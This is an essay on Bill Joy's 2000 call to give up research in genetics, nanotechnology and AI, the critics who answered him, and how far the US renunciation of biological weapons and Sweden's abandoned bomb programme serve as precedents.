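# Giving up weapons and giving up research fields: how far state renunciations can guide limits on genetics, nanotechnology and AI

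## The 2000 call to give up research fields, and its weapons precedents

Several governments have given up weapons that they had made or could have made. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, Sweden dropped its plans for an atomic bomb, and South Africa took apart the six bombs it had built. In April 2000, the American computer scientist Bill Joy proposed a much larger renunciation in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He wanted humanity to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge in three mostly civilian fields, which he called GNR for short: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, under which he included artificial intelligence. He used the American decision on biological weapons as a model and as his main evidence that people can do such a thing.

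Joy had cofounded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, had earlier worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and was not hostile to technology. His unease began in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In it, Kurzweil expected people to gain near immortality by merging with robots, and Joy felt sure he was understating the dangers. The passage that troubled Joy most described a society so dependent on its machines that it could no longer switch them off. He learned on the next page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but still thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

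### How Joy arrived at relinquishment

Joy first compared GNR with the weapons of the twentieth century. Making a nuclear weapon required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. He expected GNR to require only knowledge, without big facilities or rare materials, so small groups and even individuals could cause accidents and abuses. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

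Self-replication makes the danger worse because an organism or machine that can copy itself may keep spreading long after whoever released it has lost control, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that a self-copying program could take down a machine or, at worst, a network. He expected self-replication to do more damage in the physical world. Genetic engineering could produce a new plague, created by an army, by a terrorist or by mistake. Nanotechnology might produce "assemblers", molecular machines able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularized the idea, had warned that runaway replicators could ruin the biosphere within days, an outcome that people in the field called "gray goo". Joy expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal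 computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot. From there he saw only a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

Joy told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published in *Wild Duck Review*, that he worried less about a megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome nobody had foreseen. This matters for anyone using weapons treaties as a model, because the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, forbids germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, while a business venture like the one Joy feared starts with a peaceful purpose.

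Joy then considered alternatives that would not require anyone to stop. He thought emigration into space would leave most people behind and might well bring the same problems along. He discussed defensive shields at greater length, recalling the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had thought it might protect particular places at vast expense but never a whole country. Drexler had proposed using nanotechnology to build a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere itself. In the interview with Walker, he made the general point that a defender has to stop every virus, including the ones nobody has seen yet.

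This is the weakest part of Joy's case. He argued against one speculative design in nanotechnology, then applied the same conclusion to genetics and robotics in a couple of sentences. An imperfect defence can also save many people, and he seems to have come to accept this. By the time of his *New Scientist* interview, *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), his venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and he was calling for antivirals, rapid diagnosis and vaccines that manufacturers can produce quickly.

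In 2000, though, Joy believed he had ruled out everything else. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote. By this he meant limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, but he never listed them. He thought that golden rice, a crop with built-in vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, and in one place he wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", so he can hardly have meant to end all genetics research. Elsewhere he wrote about each of the three fields as a whole. Much of the quarrel that followed came from this vagueness.

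### The "shining example"

Joy used weapons as evidence that people can stop. The United States, he wrote, had abandoned the development of biological weapons on its own and without preconditions. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others, including terrorists, to copy, so a country that pioneers them creates a threat to itself. Joy also cited the treaties that followed, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. He hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help make such decisions a habit, and thought that even a cut to 100 worldwide could remove the threat of extinction. He also mentioned a failed precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have handed nuclear weapons work to an international agency.

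Joy's footnote on the biological case refers to a lecture by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (Meselson, 1999) gives the same reasoning as Joy but includes two facts that he left out. The Biological Weapons Convention had no organisation, inspections or sanctions, and the Soviet Union, where people in the weapons programme thought the American renunciation was a hoax, went on preparing to use biological weapons on a large scale. The example therefore supports less than Joy used it to argue, because it is good evidence that a state can stop unilaterally but not that its main rival will follow.

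Joy also used "relinquishment" for two things that are better kept apart. One is renunciation, a government's decision to stop developing, making or holding a particular weapon. The other is relinquishment in a narrower sense, which means giving up the knowledge from which somebody might make the weapon, and that knowledge usually has other uses. Specialists call a technology dual-use when civilian work and harmful or military work draw on largely the same tools and skills. Meselson's lecture describes a plant in Indiana that the United States had equipped in 1944 to produce anthrax. Some years after the war, the plant passed to industry and made antibiotics, so the government could give up anthrax bombs without giving up fermentation.

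Joy was at least partly aware of all this. Well before he came to the "shining example", he had pointed out that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came largely out of government laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR almost exclusively, for profits he called phenomenal. He thought that in 1945 one could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well, and bomb tests could be detected by their radioactivity. Military and commercial work in GNR cannot be separated in the same way. The harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that anyone has stopped, so GNR would need verification like that for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as in laboratories. Companies would have to open up proprietary information, perhaps in exchange for new protections for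 intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would need something like a Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

He did not mention that the verification regime he wanted to enlarge, the one for biological weapons, did not exist. Diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating declarations and on-site measures when he wrote. In November 2001 John Bolton, who led the American delegation, told the convention's members that the draft protocol was "dead, and is not going to be resurrected" (*Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, Issues in Science and Technology).

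His remark about nuclear technology also needs qualifying, which requires some background. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and the same kind of equipment can reach the few percent that most power stations need or the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and reprocessing extracts it chemically from the spent fuel. Because enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses, the International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, they get access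 to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty still stands, but its members agree on less and less. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes a conference that deadlocked over Iran, after other regional disputes had caused those of 2015 and 2022 to fail.

### Kurzweil: which level to give up

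Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*, accepting most of his premises. He thought the dangers were real, and noted that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who called the technologies impossible. But he rejected Joy's call to give up research fields, at least in its broad form.

He objected that a halt to bioengineering would cancel treatments for millions of people with cancer and other terrible diseases because somebody might one day misuse the same methods. He also argued that a company or nation that gave up technological advance while others went on would be committing "economic suicide". He doubted that nanotechnology was a single thing a government could stop, since miniaturisation runs through all of technology and many separate projects advance it for different reasons. Lastly, he argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground,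 beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the deadly skills.

Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous applications but keeping the field. He took his examples from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, had proposed a guideline that researchers should not build physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. A second rule would ban replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each device must fetch those instructions from a central secure server, so whoever runs the server can stop the copying. Kurzweil admitted that this is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own genes. He also wanted regulators, technical defences specific to each technology,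 and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

Joy responds to most of this, though some of his answers are better than others. His answer about money is weak. He quoted Thoreau as saying that people are rich in proportion to what they can afford to let alone, which may be true but gives a firm no reason to stop while its competitors carry on. By 2006 he had a more practical idea, and suggested to Huang that companies should have to insure against the catastrophes they might cause. This would make dangerous products expensive and push the worst off the market.

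Joy's argument is stronger on underground research. He took from Meselson the idea that the pioneer does the difficult part and everyone else copies. If the leading laboratories never do the difficult part, an underground group has to do it alone, with fewer people and less equipment. But this argument holds only while the difficult part is still undone. Joy also believed that GNR would soon be cheap and easy enough for almost anybody, and at that point restraint by the leading laboratories would no longer keep it from others. The two claims are consistent if the laboratories stop early, before they have made the work easy, and Joy did write that the last chance to assert control was approaching fast.

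Kurzweil used the computer virus as his test case for managing such dangers. Destructive programs that copy themselves already existed, and he estimated that defences had kept the damage well below a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that a lethal replicator would provoke a far more vigorous response. Perhaps it would, but a vigorous response to something that spreads from person to person can still come too late for many people. Computer users also have the advantage of being able to disconnect the machine.

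Joy and Kurzweil were closer on how much to give up than the titles of their essays suggest. Kurzweil wrote that if they disagreed, it was on the "granularity" of relinquishment. Joy moved toward Kurzweil's position. In a 2006 interview, he mainly argued for limits on access to particular information, such as the gene sequences of dangerous pathogens, which he thought would greatly reduce the risk with little harm to innovation. He was also enthusiastic about carbon nanotubes and said that his company had put $100 million into new materials.

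### More and Dertouzos: consent and foresight

The philosopher Max More had replied sooner, in May 2000, with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He wrote on behalf of the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. More challenged Joy's hope that people might "agree, as a species" on what to give up. He answered that six billion people had not agreed and would not, many of them because they badly needed the medical and material benefits. He added that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and comparatively easy to detect. More argued that stopping every company, state and hidden group from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require force, and that controlling knowledge had in the past meant book burning, forbidden ideas and science under state orders.

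More thought careless or hostile developers would ignore even Kurzweil's narrow version of relinquishment, so open societies ought to speed up and build their defences first. He regarded unilateral relinquishment as a form of unilateral disarmament. He also objected on moral grounds. Ageing and disease kill people every day, and he counted each year of delay as a harm to those who die in it. He added that survival was not his highest value, so he might refuse relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival.

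Joy cannot answer that last point with facts, because the two men disagree about what matters. He can answer the point about disarmament, since the American renunciation was itself unilateral and the case for it was that stopping made the country safer, whatever the Soviet Union did. In reply, More would have to show why the same could not hold for, say, an engineered pathogen that no army needs. More's argument is stronger where the same technology both threatens and defends, and he believed this was true of all three fields.

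Joy was franker about consent than More allowed. In the interview with Walker, he said that society lacked the institutions to make such a choice and would have to invent them. He also doubted that people would collectively choose a world in which everything is possible. The objection about consent therefore applies to the risks too, since the six billion had not voted for those either. The problem of coercion remains, because a rule enforced by inspectors constrains people in a way that unplanned technological change does not, and Joy offered no scheme for keeping his inspectors in check.

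Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, raised a different objection in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000). He argued that people cannot tell where their inventions will lead, so they cannot know which ones to forgo. In his own field, he noted, engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the American defence research agency DARPA started the Arpanet, the ancestor of the internet, to avoid buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which neither was built to do. He thought hindsight hardly helps, because society still cannot say whether cars or nuclear power were good on balance. He would wait for evidence of danger and stop when danger was imminent. He also saw nothing in the research of the time that pointed to intelligent machines,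 a judgement that the AI systems of the 2020s have made out of date.

Joy could accept nearly all of the examples. He had started from unforeseen consequences himself, citing resistance to antibiotics and DDT, but he drew the opposite lesson. If nobody can predict what a technology will do, that is a reason for care when one of the possible outcomes is irreversible. The rule of stopping once danger is imminent suits a hazard that grows slowly and in plain view, but Joy feared that the breakthrough to self-replication could come suddenly. Kurzweil unexpectedly supports him on foresight. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters in the same magazine, he pointed out that one need not foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in every college biology laboratory being able to make new pathogens. Dertouzos's argument does count against the wide version of relinquishment, because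 the further a ban reaches back from a weapon into the research behind it, the less anyone can know about what it removes, and a ban on a whole field also removes the uses that nobody has thought of.

All four men wrote mostly about what somebody should decide. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two scholars of technology and organisations, doubted that a single decision was needed. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) discussed genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s. European regulators, Indian protesters and shoppers then obstructed them, although no one had renounced the technology. The firm behind StarLink, an engineered maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it and faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up where it should not have. Brown and Duguid thought that such institutions could act as the brakes Joy could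 not find, and that new ones would have to follow. Customers could refuse genetically modified crops, but nobody can refuse an escaped pathogen, although Brown and Duguid note that artificial replicators would at first be fragile and depend on surroundings that people control.

### Four questions

The dispute leaves four questions to put to any case in which people gave up a weapon or tried to limit a field.

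1. Who decides? An American president could close a biological weapons programme because his government owned it. Thousands of companies and universities carry on GNR research, in many countries, and Joy admitted that no institution existed to decide for them.

2. What does refusal cost, and whom? A state that judges a weapon useless or dangerous to itself may lose very little by giving it up. Kurzweil's firms would lose their markets, and the patients whom he and More had in mind would lose treatments, without having had any part in the decision.

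3. How does know-how spread? The biological precedent depends on a first step that is hard and later copies that are easy. It matters, then, whether the knowledge sits in secret plants and guarded materials, in the practised hands of a few specialists, or in files that anyone can download.

4. What exactly do people give up? It may be a bomb, or a narrow technique such as a replicator that can live outdoors, or a whole area of inquiry. A government that renounces a weapon commonly keeps the science behind it, as the United States kept microbiology and Sweden kept its reactors.

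## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1970

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the United States had been preparing for germ warfare since 1942. The Army Chemical Corps ran the programme at three main sites: a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and a factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, which made the agents and loaded them into bomblets, bombs and spray tanks (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*).

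Jonathan Tucker lists the contents of the U.S. stockpile in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. It held the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia (rabbit fever), which were meant to kill, and the agents of brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which would mostly have left people too ill to fight. It also held two toxins, or poisons made by living things: botulinum and a staphylococcal toxin with effects like food poisoning. According to the State Department's October 1969 *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, the Army also kept wheat rust, a crop disease, and replaced 16 tons of it a year because the agents decay. Stocks of the lethal germs were much smaller. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, cites an inventory with 220 pounds of anthrax.

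The Army had tested biological weapons on a large scale. In Operation Shady Grove in 1964, a bomber sprayed infectious bacteria over the Pacific on 20 nights, upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. Tucker writes that in the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

### How Nixon came to decide

Melvin Laird, the defense secretary in charge of the programme, prompted the review that ended it. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and how the government presented them to the public. On 28 May Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59), told the agencies to examine the threat, the usefulness of the weapons, the aims of research, and whether to ratify the Geneva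 Protocol of 1925, which bans the first use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war.

Laird had good reason to expect trouble. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 nerve gas from a test at Dugway had killed thousands of sheep. Newspapers and members of Congress were asking about the transport of chemical weapons and hundreds of accidental infections at Fort Detrick. In *The Ban on Biological Weapons*, a staff college thesis, Army major Ramsden (1971) describes criticism peaking in mid-1969, just as Britain was proposing a treaty covering only biological weapons. No administration had reviewed the policy for more than 15 years.

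The Pentagon could not agree on an answer. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of the papers, the Pentagon's contribution to the study came late, and Kissinger had to move the deadline from 5 September to 5 October. Laird asked to see his department's papers on the main issues as they were drafted, and reminded an assistant secretary that he had requested the study himself. His office wanted to keep only defensive research, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, also wanted to keep the weapons. By the time the National Security Council met, every other agency had sided with Laird.

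Mauroni (2014) reprints the minutes of that meeting, held on 18 November, in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. Nixon began by admitting that the people in the room knew little about the subject. General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, argued that the weapons deterred an attack and were cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. He said that Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but that reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Later he conceded that the chiefs cared less about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said he would like to see a minimal research programme aimed at defence.

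At the meeting, which took less than two hours, Laird said that biological weapons had no value as a deterrent and that the government should renounce them. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, doubted their value for retaliation. In October he had told Kissinger that he agreed with a panel of scientists who wanted to end the offensive programme and destroy the stocks. Once Wheeler had given way, nobody argued at length for keeping the weapons, and the discussion moved on to tear gas and publicity.

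Nixon announced his decision at the White House on 25 November. The United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence. It would keep its chemical weapons for retaliation but would not use them first. Kissinger sent the agencies their orders the same day in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35. Joy was right that the act was unilateral and came without preconditions. Nixon had not waited for a treaty or a Soviet promise, although Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had come to the council prepared to say that he knew very little about Soviet capabilities.

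### The reasons, and Joy's account of them

Joy attributed the decision to the ease of copying such weapons. Matthew Meselson, whose lecture he cited, had been making much the same argument since 1963. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalled touring Fort Detrick in 1963 and asking a colonel why the Army made anthrax spores. The colonel replied that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop, since a rich country with nuclear arms should want such powerful weapons to stay too expensive for anyone else. People who shared the worry called biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb".

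Meselson and Kissinger had been friends at Harvard. After Nixon's election they ran into each other at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked him what to do about chemical and biological weapons. Meselson then wrote several papers for him. He had also organised support outside the government, and the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) credits him with encouraging more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition.

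Even so, ease of copying comes up only briefly in the official papers. Kissinger's staff wrote that virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents, but they were describing the threat, and the only remedies they saw were public health and perhaps better warning devices. Before the November meeting, Kissinger sent Nixon a paper with the case for keeping only research. According to the paper, nuclear weapons already deterred a large biological attack, and it was doubtful that anyone could control germs or rely on their effects. Using germs first might escalate a war, and most nations would consider it illegal, while continued research would guard against technical surprise. The case did not include the point that biological weapons would be cheap to copy, and nobody raises it in the minutes of the meeting.

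The more important problem was that biological retaliation would be slow. A country under attack would have to notice that people were falling ill and work out why, then send its own germs and wait for the enemy to fall ill. DuBridge estimated about two weeks for incubation and two more for retaliation. Nuclear retaliation would take effect at once. Biological weapons therefore made most sense for a country that intended to strike first, and the United States had already ruled out first use of lethal biological weapons.

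Tucker is sceptical of the official reasons. Nixon said that the weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics, but Tucker objects that they had behaved fairly predictably in field trials and that no agent in the arsenal spread from person to person. He finds it plausible that planners feared a poor man's atomic bomb, and that Nixon was trying to persuade poorer countries that the weapons were not worth having. If so, Joy's account is closer to the truth than the papers suggest. But DuBridge and Laird also doubted the weapons in secret, when they had no foreign audience to mislead. The trials also do not refute the objection about delay, because a cloud that reliably infects a city still takes days or weeks to affect a war.

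Laird also wanted to save the chemical weapons, and told the council so. People who opposed germ warfare tended to oppose nerve gas as well, and he called it a trap to discuss the two together. NSDM 35 accordingly abolished the official term "chemical and biological warfare". Two weeks later Laird sent a memorandum asking officials to speak of chemical warfare and biological research. Tucker thinks Nixon may have given up the biological programme partly to deflect criticism of Vietnam while keeping the option to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. The United States kept its chemical weapons until a later treaty required their destruction.

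Public revulsion made the bargain attractive. The day before the council met, Laird told Kissinger that biological research was defensible but nobody could support biological warfare. Nixon called the public relations "very important", and after the announcement he had Kissinger stress to the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Ramsden, who had no access to the secret papers, weighed public pressure, the hope of stopping the weapons' spread, and the practical problems of using them. He concluded that the practical problems were decisive, and the papers released since mostly support him.

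This weakens the precedent for Joy's purpose. He expected dangerous techniques in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to work well and make money, and ease of copying would be a reason to give them up even then. The council gave up weapons that most of its members thought the United States would never use, and the country had nuclear weapons to fall back on. A firm with a successful product has no comparable reason to stop.

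### Who lost, and why they could not stop it

The Army Chemical Corps lost the most. It had spent more than 25 years building the biological programme, and by January 1970 Fort Detrick had cut its research by about a third and its staff by about 15 percent. But the corps had no seat at the council. Wheeler spoke for the armed forces as a whole, and he cared more about nerve gas, which the corps would keep.

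The armed services also had little interest in biological weapons. Meselson recalled that the Army's weapons developers needed one of the services to buy what they invented, and that Fort Detrick had great trouble finding a buyer for any biological weapon. Commanders wanted to know how many aircraft a mission would need, which depended on the dose that infects a human being. The Army had found that dose for tularemia by infecting volunteers, Seventh-day Adventists who objected to military service, and treating them when they fell ill. As far as Meselson knew, the Air Force still did not want a tularemia weapon. He may have overstated the services' lack of interest, since Tucker describes filled munitions in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff. Still, biological weapons had few defenders when Laird turned against them, because the services hardly wanted them.

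Laird later acknowledged that he had overcome the chiefs' opposition. Ramsden found no publicised military resistance after the announcement, and 35 of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter praising it. No industry defended the programme either. Some universities and private companies lost research contracts from Fort Detrick, but no company had a commercial market for anthrax bombs. The government owned the weapons and was their only user. Nixon could end the programme with an order to his own departments, without passing a law or compensating an industry.

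### Toxins and the edge of the ban

Officials were unsure whether Nixon's November order had banned toxins, which come from living organisms but are not alive and cannot multiply in a victim's body. The Army had less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins in bulk, at least 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, and about 23,000 old rifle cartridges filled with botulinum. Officials thought the bulk stocks offered only a token military capability. On 31 December, Kissinger ordered another study to settle the question of whether the ban covered toxins.

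His review group met on 29 January 1970 and spent much of the meeting on definitions. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, thought an agent should count as biological only if it reproduces itself, which would make toxins chemical weapons. Others pointed out that the effects of toxins were hard to tell from those of a disease, except that victims could not infect anyone else. Toxins were also hard to class as chemical because the Army could at that time make them in quantity only by growing organisms, in much the same equipment it would use for germ weapons.

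The group had three options. Option I would allow the government to develop, produce and stockpile all toxins. Option II would allow this only for synthetic toxins and limit work on toxins from bacteria to defensive research. Option III would limit work on all toxins to defensive research, however they were made.

McRae saw that Option I would let the Army back into biological production "by the back door". Frank Shakespeare, the head of the government's information agency, thought it would undo the whole effect of Nixon's statement. The problem with Option II, the apparent compromise, was that a synthetic toxin can be identical to the natural one, just as synthetic penicillin is the same drug as penicillin grown in a vat. Shakespeare asked what would stop somebody from using bacteria and claiming to have used chemistry. Kissinger suggested closing the bacterial plants. He worried that Option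 III might reopen the entire chemical question, since officials would have to check whether any other chemical weapon also occurred in nature.

Civilian production was a further complication, because manufacturers must make botulinum toxin to produce the vaccine against botulism. Kissinger remarked that if civilian firms produced toxins in substantial amounts, giving up military production would mean less and be less convincing to the other side.

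The agencies stayed divided. The Joint Chiefs wanted to reserve the right to make toxins by any method, Laird's department wanted to keep only the synthetic ones, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. Meselson said that Kissinger recommended the middle option to Nixon, perhaps to avoid a fight with Laird, but Nixon chose Option III, the full renunciation. The White House announced the decision on 14 February, and the formal order, NSDM 44, followed on 20 February. Meselson also recalled Kissinger telling him that only one section of Meselson's paper on toxins had mattered to the president. That section concerned Nixon's authority and credibility, and borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial about the absurdity of accepting botulism after the earlier renunciation. This is one man's memory of a private remark, but it fits Shakespeare's warning to the review group.

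The White House gave a more practical reason in its announcement. A plant able to make toxins in significant quantities would resemble one for biological agents, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell them apart. Nixon therefore made the ban wider than McRae's scientific definition required, because a narrower one would have been less credible. This meant giving up little, since the stock was modest and had doubtful military value, and vaccine makers could go on producing botulinum toxin because the order applied only to military programmes. In a field where the neighbouring activities are profitable or save lives, widening a ban in this way would mean giving up much more.

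### What the government kept

Nixon gave up biological weapons but allowed research on them to continue. Under NSDM 35, defensive work could include research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where this was "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". For example, protecting soldiers from an anthrax aerosol may require knowing how an enemy would make one. McRae told the review group that the rule allowed all research short of engineering a weapon, so the Army could study an agent but not build a spray tank for it. When Kissinger asked whether a rival could tell defensive research on toxins from unrestricted research, Admiral Frank Vannoy, for the Joint Chiefs, answered that it would take fairly thorough inspection.

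Even Kissinger's staff had trouble following which biological work continued. In July 1970 one of them, Michael Guhin, warned that the government had no clear understanding of whether it still needed secret biological research. The Central Intelligence Agency kept a small store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. A Senate committee held hearings on the store in 1975. Wampler thinks that the allowance for offensive studies, along with earlier American statements about germ warfare, helped persuade people in the Soviet Union that the United States had never stopped. The Biological Weapons Convention could not settle such doubts because it had no inspections, and the secret Soviet programme continued.

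Civilian microbiology continued as before. Hospitals, drug companies and universities kept their cultures, fermenters and trained staff, and biologists were free to begin the work that became genetic engineering after 1973. Some of the military's own buildings were also turned over to civilian use. At the November meeting, Nixon had suggested moving some programmes to the health department, which would still supply the information the military needed. He said such a move "relaxes the scientists". In July 1970 Laird planned to cut the biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and to transfer both the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick and the production plant at Pine Bluff to the health department. Nixon ordered that Fort Detrick become a centre for cancer research. The health department took over the Pine Bluff plant in 1971 and used it to create the National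 Center for Toxicological Research.

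## Sweden drops its bomb plans and keeps nuclear power

Nixon gave up germ weapons and toxins within nine months of ordering a review, but Sweden took more than twenty years to decide against building an atomic bomb. A couple of weeks after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, the Swedish military command asked FOA, the country's new defence research agency, how Sweden might use the technology. FOA answered in 1948 that the prospects were good, since Sweden had capable scientists and plenty of uranium, although in low-grade ore. In August 1968 the government signed the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, and Swedish companies went on building nuclear power stations. The historian Thomas Jonter has reconstructed the years in between, largely from the archives of FOA and its civilian partner.

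### One programme for electricity and bombs

The civilian partner was AB Atomenergi (AE), which the government set up in 1947 to develop nuclear power. The state owned four-sevenths of it, and 24 firms, mostly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, owned the rest. In December 1949 AE and FOA agreed that FOA would design the bomb and study its effects, while AE would produce uranium, make fuel, build reactors and extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Most of FOA's nuclear physicists moved to AE the next summer. In his study of the company, Jonter explains that Sweden had too few specialists and too little money for both organisations to do the same work.

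The planners wanted to be self-sufficient because the United States tightly restricted its nuclear exports. They thought enriching uranium was too expensive, so they needed reactors that run on natural uranium. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Ordinary or "light" water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium, but heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer.

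Heavy-water reactors also suited the military. Bomb designers want plutonium-239, but the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up, and plutonium-240 can set off a bomb too early. FOA asked AE to plan for plutonium containing no more than 2 percent plutonium-240, or alternatively 3.5 percent. Operators can keep the share low by changing the fuel often, preferably without shutting the reactor down.

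FOA had a fairly clear idea of the weapon by November 1955. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) describes a design weighing only about 100 kilograms, including 6 kilograms of plutonium. FOA preferred plutonium to enriched uranium partly because most of the spending would still benefit the power programme if parliament refused the bomb. The goal became 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading force. In 1962 a military study group put their cost at about 5 percent of the defence budget over ten years.

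AE's first power reactor, at Ågesta south of Stockholm, opened in 1963 and mostly heated a suburb. The larger reactor at Marviken, near Norrköping, could change its fuel while running, which Ågesta could not. According to *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), a history by the arms control specialist Andreas Persbo, the AE manager in charge of reactor projects recalled that his team had wanted this feature for purely economic reasons. He said they had mentioned its military value to the management, but nobody had ordered them to include the feature.

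The shared programme served the military poorly. AE advised in January 1958 that a reactor built only for weapons would be cheaper and simpler than one that served both purposes. ASEA, the engineering firm that worked on Marviken, calculated in 1962 that the reactor could not make enough weapons-grade plutonium and a worthwhile amount of electricity at the same time. The military also had to wait for the civilian engineers. In 1959 planners expected a first bomb in 1966, but by 1962 they expected it in 1972.

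### Erlander waits

Only a small circle knew of these plans until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives soon agreed with him, and the Liberals leaned toward his view. The governing Social Democrats were split, and their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent of the bomb. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, who had studied some physics at university, at first wanted Sweden to have the weapons.

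In February 1956 Erlander asked his party's board to put off the decision. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), he argued that the government did not yet know enough about the technology, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Waiting helped both camps, because opponents could keep campaigning and engineers could keep preparing. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out of the meeting, but the board agreed to wait until 1958.

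By then scientists were confident that Sweden could build a bomb, and the government had two research programmes ready. The "device programme" would lead to a weapon, while the "protection programme" would study how to defend Sweden against other countries' weapons. Erlander's government recommended the protection programme and left open whether to build a bomb, and parliament agreed in July 1958. The two programmes were fairly close in size. FOA expected the device programme to need 395 people and 120 million kronor, and the protection programme 283 people and 100 million.

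Opponents used the delay to campaign. In 1958, 21 authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that led to the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The network sent well-known academics and cultural figures to speak and debate, and barred communists from its platforms to avoid being discredited. Unions, churches and temperance groups also opposed the bomb. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes favoured Swedish nuclear weapons and 36 percent opposed them. By 1965, 17 percent were in favour and 69 percent were against.

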